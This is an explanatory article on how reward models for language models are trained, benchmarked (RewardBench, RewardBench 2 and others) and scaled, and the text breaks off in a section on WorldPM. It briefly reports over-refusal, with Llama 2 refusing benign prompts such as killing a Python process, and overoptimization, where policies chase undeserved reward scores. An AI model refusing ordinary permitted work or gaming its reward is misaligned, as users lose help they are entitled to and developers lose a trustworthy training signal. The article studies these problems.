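# Reward models: how accuracy changes with size, and how they judge refusals and reasoning

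## What is a reward model, and what does its accuracy mean?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone has marked one answer as better than another. They then use its scores to train or steer a second language model, the policy, which writes the answers that users see. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

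Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check code by running tests, or check a sum against the known total, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use such checks directly as rewards. No program can check a cover letter that way, but most people can say which of two cover letters is better. A reward model turns many such choices into scores for letters that nobody has compared.

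### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen (the better) and the other rejected. To collect pairs for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones) within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists checks against a known answer and judgements by another language model as alternatives to human labels.

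A reward model begins as an ordinary language model, called the starting model. The starting model converts text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Developers replace the last layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. OpenAI's team did this to a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. They chose that size because it saved computing power and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

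At first the number means nothing. To give it a meaning, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and the training loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice:

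loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the implied probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the annotator picked the other answer, the same scores would imply a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The strength of each pair's effect on the score difference equals one minus the probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the strongest effect, as do many of the mislabelled pairs.

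The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts. OpenAI's team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

The design described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs only a single number. Developers can also train it without pairs. When each solution is either right or wrong, as in much of mathematics, they train it to output the probability that a solution is right.

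An implicit reward model is a by-product of a different way of training assistants. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before preference training. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

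r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the trained policy's probability for the answer and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two answers in a pair share one. The log-ratio that remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model at all.

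Anyone with a DPO-trained chat model and its reference model can then compute rewards from the two. If training has made one answer twenty times as likely as before and another half as likely, and β is 0.1, their rewards are about 0.30 and −0.07, which implies a 59% probability that the first is preferred. The first answer may still be very improbable, because the reward depends only on how much training changed its probability.

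Scalar and implicit reward models can differ in accuracy even when they share their data, loss and starting model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on a general chat dataset from six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On unseen pairs from the same dataset, the scalar models ranked 75.2% correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. On paraphrased or translated versions of the answers, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, the implicit models did better, ranking 72.0% correctly compared with 62.1% for the scalar models.

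Razin and colleagues attribute the scalar models' advantage to how the two kinds of model handle changes in wording. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one phrasing can leave it unchanged or lower it for another with the same meaning. In a small experiment with hand-written statements of agreement and disagreement, the implicit models ranked all the original pairs correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. The scalar models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. The team also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a closed route through every point of a network, implicit models picked out the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs without ever generating a valid one, which is strong evidence against that explanation.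 Comparing a small scalar model with a large DPO model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

A generative reward model writes a judgement, and the developer reads a score or a choice from the text. The simplest version is an off-the-shelf chat model asked which answer is better. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models for the job instead. Their basic model receives a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". A second version first writes a check of the solution, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 checks.

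In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays for three streaming services, one at $10 and two at $10 each less 20%. The proposed solution applies the discount to a single $10 rather than to $20, and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative model recalculated the price of the two discounted services, found $16 where the solution had $8, and gave a score of 0.0015. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often scalar models make this kind of mistake. Reward models of all these kinds can also score a solution step by step, in which case they are called process reward models.

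### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. The penalty for drifting keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Best-of-N, which involves no training, has the policy write N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to choose training examples, keeping high-scoring answers and discarding the rest. Each of these uses selects for high scores, including undeserved ones. At some point, raising the score further stops improving true quality or even lowers it, which researchers call overoptimization.

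### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the right answer highest. In a preference pair, the chosen answer has to outscore the rejected one, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. Random scoring gets 50% on pairs and 25% on items with one right answer among four, which make up most of *RewardBench 2*, so accuracies from the two formats are not comparable. Accuracy also ignores margins, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 count the same as scores of 1.2 and 1.19.

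The "right" answer is the one labeled as chosen, and annotators often disagree about which to choose. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6%. Citing this work, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy on early human preference test sets at between 60 and 70%.

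That range is a rule of thumb, because the rate at which annotators agree is not the same as the highest accuracy a model can reach. Suppose each label in a test set comes from one annotator, and a perfect reward model always ranks the majority's favourite first. If every pair splits annotators 84 to 16, two annotators will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but the model will match 84% of the labels. If 45% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest split annotators evenly, two annotators will still agree about 73% of the time, but the model will match only about 73% of the labels. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with a ceiling anywhere between 73% and 84%. Real scores are consistent with treating the range as approximate. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% on other contractors. Several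 open models that Lambert and colleagues tested averaged about 75% over four older test sets, although that average gives a set of 221 pairs the same weight as one of 9,000.

Some evidence suggests that many disputed pairs are nearly equal in quality. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares the verdicts of trained in-house annotators and members of the public on 209 items, with "same quality" allowed as a verdict. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw none, which a forced choice would have hidden.

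Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten margins between chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, despite having trained on the opposite label. In one pair with an average near zero, a user asks for help with a running routine, and the two answers are nearly identical questions about what sort of running or programme the user wants. The team also had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. GPT-4 is not an authority on human preference, but agreement as low as 16.4% suggests that many of the labels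 in the lowest group are wrong.

Annotators may also disagree for reasons other than carelessness or a near tie. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places annotations on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to no preference at all. A scalar reward model has no separate output for these distinctions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models score the two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Partly for these reasons, newer benchmarks favour pairs in which the rejected answer has a checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. A good reward model should come close to 100% accuracy on such pairs.

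### Helpfulness, harmlessness and refusal

For some prompts, which answer is better depends on whether the assistant should help at all. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless. Being helpful means clearly attempting the task, and being harmless means not contributing to injury to others. The two conflict when a user wants help with something harmful, and the usual solution is a refusal, an answer that declines all or part of the request. But a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless and completely useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*.

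In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", "kill" is the standard term for stopping a running program, here one written in the programming language Python. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses almost the same prompt to explain over-refusal, the rejection of benign requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a small version of Meta's Llama 2 answers the question with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities." Röttger and colleagues found that a much larger Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

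In a preference pair for the Python question, the instructions are the chosen answer and the apology is the rejected one. If "a Python process" is changed to "a person", the labels swap. A reward model that had learned only to associate "kill" with apologies would get the second pair right and the first wrong, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to over-refuse. Clear-cut cases can produce very large margins. In one example from Anthropic's data, a user asks for a singer's home address and the chosen answer is a refusal. Wang and colleagues' ten models scored the refusal 9.16 higher on average than the answer that supplied an address, which corresponds to a preference of 99.99%.

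Borderline prompts include benign questions that sound harmful, like the Python one, and requests that people disagree about how to handle. For the disputed requests, the label depends on the annotators' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same pair of answers could therefore receive opposite labels, and a reward model that had faithfully learned to predict labels made under the first instructions would lose accuracy on labels made under the second.

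## How are reward models tested?

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on whose labels it has to match and how easy the wrong answers are to spot. Before 2024, developers mostly used test sets left over from a few early RLHF projects, and these sets contained disputed labels. Several popular new preference datasets had no test set. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models.

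### RewardBench

RewardBench consists of preference pairs, so random scoring gets 50%. The four main sections contain 2,985 pairs, chosen because one answer in each is better for a checkable reason. A fifth section contains the older test sets for comparison.

| Section | Pairs | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A much stronger model wrote the chosen answer, or it received a much higher rating |
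| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, the rejected answer reads well but does not do what the prompt asked |
| Safety | 740 | One answer refuses and the other complies; which is right depends on the prompt |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | The rejected solution or program contains an error |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | People preferred the chosen answer |

The final score is an average over sections, with Prior Sets given half weight because it is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 coding pairs. With these weights, one Chat pair affects the final score about five and a half times as much as one coding pair.

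Many later papers leave out Prior Sets, which changes the overall scores. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that led the benchmark in the original paper, scored 96.9%, 76.8%, 92.2% and 97.3% on the four main sections and 74.3% on Prior Sets. Its overall score is 89.0% when Prior Sets is given half weight. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the same model at 90.8%, the plain average of the four main sections. A two-point difference between papers may therefore only reflect whether they include Prior Sets.

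The Chat section was too easy almost from the start. Eighteen of the twenty leading open models in the original paper scored above 90% on it, but only one of the twenty, ArmoRM, scored above 70% on Chat Hard. Most of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier collection designed to fool language models acting as judges. In one group of 134 pairs, the rejected answer responds to a different but closely related prompt. Starling-RM-34B, which scored 96.9% on Chat, ranked only 31.3% of these pairs correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right, so something about the off-topic answers, presumably their polish, was raising their scores.

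Scores varied most on the Reasoning section, from 35% to 97%. Many of its coding pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so a reward model has to detect a very small change to get them right. Each mathematics pair contains a human reference solution and a model's wrong one, so the two can differ in style as well as correctness.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, including several members of the original team, released a successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. (The conference's page calls it *RewardEval*.) The largest change was to the prompts. RewardBench had reused prompts from tests that developers also run on finished assistants, so a reward model's score may track an assistant's score merely because both models have trained on those prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are instead unreleased questions from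 real users, mostly from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The team compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure none overlapped.

The benchmark has 1,865 items in six domains. In five of them, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the methods for producing wrong answers differ:

- **Factuality** (475 items) uses mistakes that models made on their own, along with subtle errors that models inserted on instruction. The spontaneous mistakes proved harder to detect.
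- **Precise Instruction Following** (160) adds a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that general quality stays roughly equal.
- **Math** (183) takes the most common final answer among many attempts as provisionally correct, after which the researchers checked every item by hand.
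- **Safety** (450) pairs one correct refusal, full or partial, with three answers that comply.
- **Focus** (495) repeats the trick behind Chat Hard. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten version become the wrong answers to the original.

Ties, the sixth domain, has 102 items with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The other part depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

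lowest correct − highest incorrect > highest correct − lowest correct

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.1 and "brown" 1.8. It passes the first part because even "blue" scores higher than "brown", but it fails the second because the gap between "blue" and "brown" is only 0.3, while the spread from "red" to "blue" is 0.9. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this fault, but a policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to say "red" instead of "blue" than to say "blue" instead of "brown".

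The team used 20 models to write the answers, because answers from a single model would have given an advantage to reward models of the same family. In a side experiment on 977 prompts, they found that reward models rank the output of the model they were trained from, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do.

The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so one Ties item counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item. Generative models get a small advantage because the researchers asked each one to pick the best of the four answers and, separately, to rate every answer from 1 to 10, then reported the higher of the two scores.

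### Why four-way items are harder

Random scoring gets 25% on a four-way item. A reward model that does better than chance also scores lower on four-way items than on pairs, even if the wrong answers are no more convincing. Suppose it ranks the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time. On a four-way item, it has to rank the right answer above all three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would do so about 73% of the time (0.9³).

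The three comparisons are not independent, because they all use the right answer's score. With random scores, the right answer beats all three wrong answers 25% of the time, not the 0.5³, or 12.5%, that independence would give. It beats the first wrong answer half the time. When it does, its score is more likely to be high, so its chance of beating the second rises to 2/3. If it beats both, its chance of beating the third is 3/4. Multiplying these gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

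The model with 90% accuracy on pairs could score anywhere from 70% to 90% on four-way items. It would score 70% if it never made more than one mistake on the same item, and 90% if it scored all three wrong answers above the right one whenever it made a mistake. A reasonable middle estimate comes from assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with right answers scoring higher on average. Under that assumption, 90% on pairs becomes about 78% on four-way items, and 94% becomes about 86%.

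Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the top model on RewardBench in October 2024, fell from 93.8% to 75.8%. On the bell-curve assumption, roughly 8 of those 18 points come from the change from pairs to four-way items. The rest presumably comes from harder material, especially Precise Instruction Following, where the model scored only 40.3%. Some researchers undo the change of format. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, splits each four-way item into three pairs, so its accuracies will look higher than official ones for the same reward model.

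The highest score at release was 77.2%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, and seven other models scored within two points of it. Some domains are so small that chance in the selection of test items gives each average a standard error of about one point, so the order of those eight models means very little.

### Where the labels come from

Other teams released competing benchmarks between RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Their most important difference is what counts as a "right" answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the main ones, including RMB and PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations).

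| Benchmark | What decides the right answer | Format |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Correctness; wrong answers contain small planted errors | Pairs, at three levels of difficulty |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with checks by people | Pairs and best-of-N |
| PPE Preference | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | 16,000 pairs |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers and automatic tests | Pairs and best-of-N, from 32 answers per prompt |
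| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Pairs |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. Its votes, which PPE Preference uses as labels, are the most direct evidence here of what users like, but these labels are also open to dispute. None of the 24 earlier scalar models that Liu and colleagues tested scored above 64.2% on PPE Preference, including several that exceeded 93% on RewardBench. The same team's best new model later reached 79.8%, so a good part of the earlier models' shortfall must have been due to their own errors rather than disputed labels.

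Tests based on verified correctness avoid disputes over which answer is better, but they cover a narrower range of tasks. PPE Correctness draws on established tests of mathematics, programming, science knowledge and instruction following, in which a program or an answer key determines whether an answer is right. RM-Bench also varies style separately from correctness. It compares three versions of the right answer with three of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more impressive style. An updated version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 88.9% on the easy comparisons, 71.9% on those with matching styles and 42.1% on the hard ones. Its average of 67.6% hides the fact that it preferred the wrong answer in most of the hard comparisons.

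Using a language model for the labels is cheap and works for any subject, but a reward model can then score well by sharing the labeller's habits. This could happen on RMB, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scores 73.8% on RMB and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model INF-ORM scores 70.5%, although GPT-4o trails INF-ORM by more than eight points on RewardBench. But GPT-4o also beats INF-ORM on PPE Preference, where human users cast the votes, and on PPE Correctness. Shared habits may contribute to the RMB result, but these scores can be explained without them.

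RewardBench 2 used two models to label and filter its Factuality items. GPT-4o first labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. Both models had therefore agreed with the remaining labels, yet when Malik and colleagues tested them as judges on these items, Claude matched 73.3% of the labels and GPT-4o only 56.8%. The wording of the task probably explains much of this drop in agreement, because the filter had Claude look for the most accurate answer, while the benchmark has judges choose the best answer or rate each one. A generative model's score can depend heavily on the prompt its testers write.

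### Saturation and overlap

By late 2024, the top scores on RewardBench were close to 100%. Liu, Zeng and their colleagues at Skywork AI reached 93.8% with their released 27-billion-parameter model and 96.8% with one trained on more carefully filtered data. They held back the second model for more testing and wrote that they could not tell whether its score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

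A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues supports this worry. It compared 31 leading open models on RewardBench and seven newer test sets. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the other sets sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. The table shows a selection of the results to illustrate this range. Its last column is the mean of PPE Preference, PPE Correctness, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

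| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 45.5 | 64.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 64.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

Starling and the first Skywork model are 13 points apart on RewardBench and 30 on RewardBench 2, but they are level on the other five benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B came second on RewardBench 2 at release, but its mean on the other five is the lowest of the 24 earlier scalar models in the comparison.

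The two RewardBenches agree with each other much better than either agrees with the other five benchmarks. Across those 24 models, the correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 is 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. The correlation between RewardBench and the mean of the other five is 0.31, but this figure is less reliable, because leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B alone raises it to 0.57. Even so, RewardBench 2 differs less from the original than its new prompts suggest. It keeps part of the original's design, most obviously in Focus, and a reward model that scores well on one is likely to score well on the other.

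The problem is worse because many of the models are related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If the shared data happens to suit the benchmark, all 16 scores rise together, so 20 high scores from this group are much weaker evidence of general progress than 20 independent ones would be.

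Malik and colleagues found a hint of this. They trained about 120 reward models without tuning them to the original RewardBench, and compared them with models from other developers. Scores on the old and new benchmarks were less closely correlated for the outside models, which the team suggests is because some developers had optimised for the original. Training data also affected the results. A model trained on the Skywork preference data scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while one built from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model but trained on the Allen Institute's own data scored 71.3% and 74.3%. An average over domains can hide a trade-off of that size almost completely.

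### Contamination

A high score can also come from contamination, which is when the training data includes test material. The usual way to detect it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to search for identical runs of words or characters in both datasets. This method misses close paraphrases, such as a mathematics problem with different numbers.

In 2024 the RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues at Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and the RewardBench team suspected that this model had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Liu and colleagues then searched for runs of more than seven words shared with the benchmark. They found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts in their own data, 381 in the popular dataset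 Nectar and 800 in another dataset, Preference 700K. Many of the open models on the RewardBench leaderboard had trained on one of these datasets.

Contamination was widespread, but it may not have inflated scores. When the team removed the overlapping pairs from the suspect dataset and retrained both of its models, their RewardBench scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. A plausible reason the overlap didn't help is that only the prompts had leaked. The training pairs had their own answers, labelled by another reward model, so memorising them would not reveal which of the benchmark's two answers was the chosen one. The researchers guessed that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. This was one experiment on one dataset, and it did not test a model trained on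 the benchmark's actual answers. It does suggest that prompt overlap contributed little to the high scores of late 2024, and that similar data and repeated tuning are more likely causes.

For their second series, the Skywork team deleted every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any of the benchmarks. They later searched for shared runs as short as five words, this time including the answers, and used a language model to dismiss matches on common phrases. They found no further contamination, which makes it less likely that the series owes its scores, some of the highest on record, to training on test material.

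### Scores in 2026

RewardBench 2 left much more room for improvement than its predecessor, and developers have already used up a lot of it. In 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model in the second Skywork series scored 84.1%, and an experimental release of the same size, trained on additional relabelled data, scored 86.5%. The experimental model scored 99.2% on Focus and 97.3% on Safety, so those domains can measure almost no further improvement. It scored only 67.8% on Precise Instruction Following.

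In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, as a judge without retraining it. Their system works through 100 labelled items from each domain, writes a page of guidance on how to judge that domain, and puts the guidance into the judge's prompt. They report that the model scored 86.8% with the guidance and 68.3% without it.

This figure is not comparable with the official average, because the team excluded Ties and those 100 items. The experimental Skywork model averages 87.1% on the same five domains with all items included. The two are about level, so these figures show no sign of a large advance between 2025 and 2026. Only 60 instruction-following items remained in the held-out test, so the judge's 76.1% in that domain has a standard error of more than five points.

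The gain of more than 18 points is impressive for a method that changes only the prompt, but it is unclear how much of it reflects better judgement. The 100 examples and their labels come from the benchmark itself, so the model can learn the benchmark's conventions about which answer counts as right from the guidance. The safety score, where those conventions matter most, rose from 68.0% to 96.4%.

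## How much more accurate are larger reward models?

Teams that trained reward models of several sizes on the same data in the same way mostly found that larger models are more accurate. The gain from doubling the number of parameters ranges from under half a point to more than three points, depending on the test. Leaderboards are a poor guide to the effect of size because reward models of different sizes usually also differ in their training data and starting models. On RewardBench 2, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model outscores the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM by more than seven points.

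### The first fits

An early formula for accuracy comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained scalar reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. Every model went through the comparisons only once, so its accuracy partway through training also showed roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the comparisons about helpfulness, the team fitted

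accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore score 72%.

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning, accuracy rises by about 0.5 points with each doubling of the parameters (0.007 × 0.693) and about 1.0 points with each doubling of the data. With base 10, the gains would be only 0.2 and 0.5 points. In any base, doubling the data raises accuracy slightly more than quadrupling the parameters.

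With natural logarithms and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, which has 4,000 times as many parameters. With the same number of comparisons, a model would need about nine quadrillion parameters to reach 80%. A model with 100 billion parameters could reach 80% with about 17 million comparisons. These estimates show how weak the fitted effect of size is, but they aren't forecasts, because the formula ignores the fact that disputed labels limit accuracy.

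The formula also applies only to the helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues found less regular trends when they mixed these with harmlessness comparisons. On an older OpenAI dataset of comparisons between summaries, they could not find a simple fit. Accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggested this might be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries, but did not test the idea.

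OpenAI had found a similarly small effect of size a few months earlier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Its reward models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the final versions were trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4 points, with a noisier trend. At that rate, the largest model would be about three points more accurate than the smallest, and fewer than two doublings of the data would produce the same gain. More data is not always better, however. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that pooling nearly all the popular open preference datasets did not beat their own curated mixture.

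Label noise makes these gains look smaller than they are. Suppose 20% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A reward model that picks the better answer 86% of the time will match 71.6% of the labels, and one that picks it 87% of the time will match 72.2%, so a one-point improvement shows up as 0.6 points. The effect of size should therefore look larger on tests with cleaner labels.

### Tulu 2 and Qwen 1.5

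RewardBench has cleaner labels than the older test sets. Lambert and colleagues used it to compare different sizes of model within two chat model families, the Allen Institute's Tulu 2 (built on Meta's Llama 2) and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Both families were trained with DPO, so the team tested them as implicit reward models.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
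| Tulu 2 7B | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 73.4 | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 68.7 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 68.2 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 42.3 |

Tulu 2 gained 4.4 points from a tenfold increase in size, or about 1.3 points per doubling. More than half of that gain came from the Safety section. Reasoning improved by only 2.3 points, and Chat had no room to improve.

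Among the Qwen 1.5 models, the one with 14 billion parameters scored highest, and the largest scored lower than the smallest. Lambert and colleagues think the likely cause is "out of distribution generalization challenges", meaning that the test pairs differ from the models' training data. This doesn't fully explain why, from the smallest model to the largest, the Chat score rose by 8.7 points while the Reasoning score fell by 4.9, a fall too large to attribute to chance in the selection of test items.

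The Chat scores also suggest that these results are weak evidence about scalar reward models. The chat model with 72 billion parameters ranked only 62.3% of the pairs in that section correctly by implicit reward, although the pairs are easy and the model can surely tell most of the good answers from the bad. Implicit reward reflects how much training changed the probability of each answer, so Qwen's results may depend more on how its developers trained each model than on how well larger models judge.

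### WorldPM

The largest experiment on scalar models of different sizes is *WorldPM* (World Preference Modeling), by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba. They used votes from internet forums instead of paid annotators. Anthropic's researchers had already used forum comparisons to prepare their reward models for training on human feedback. The Alibaba team wanted to know whether this preparatory stage would keep improving the models as they added data and parameters.

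The team took two replies to the same post and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as chosen. To pick a forum, they trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site. The model trained on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, averaged 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 83.3% and matched the votes in Chatbot Arena as often as the model trained on the whole network. Much of what it learned about good answers evidently carried over to other subjects.

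They then collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. Along the way, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, none of them drawn from the forums. The results fell into three groups:

- **Adversarial tests**, in which the wrong answer reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes, roughly following a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage.
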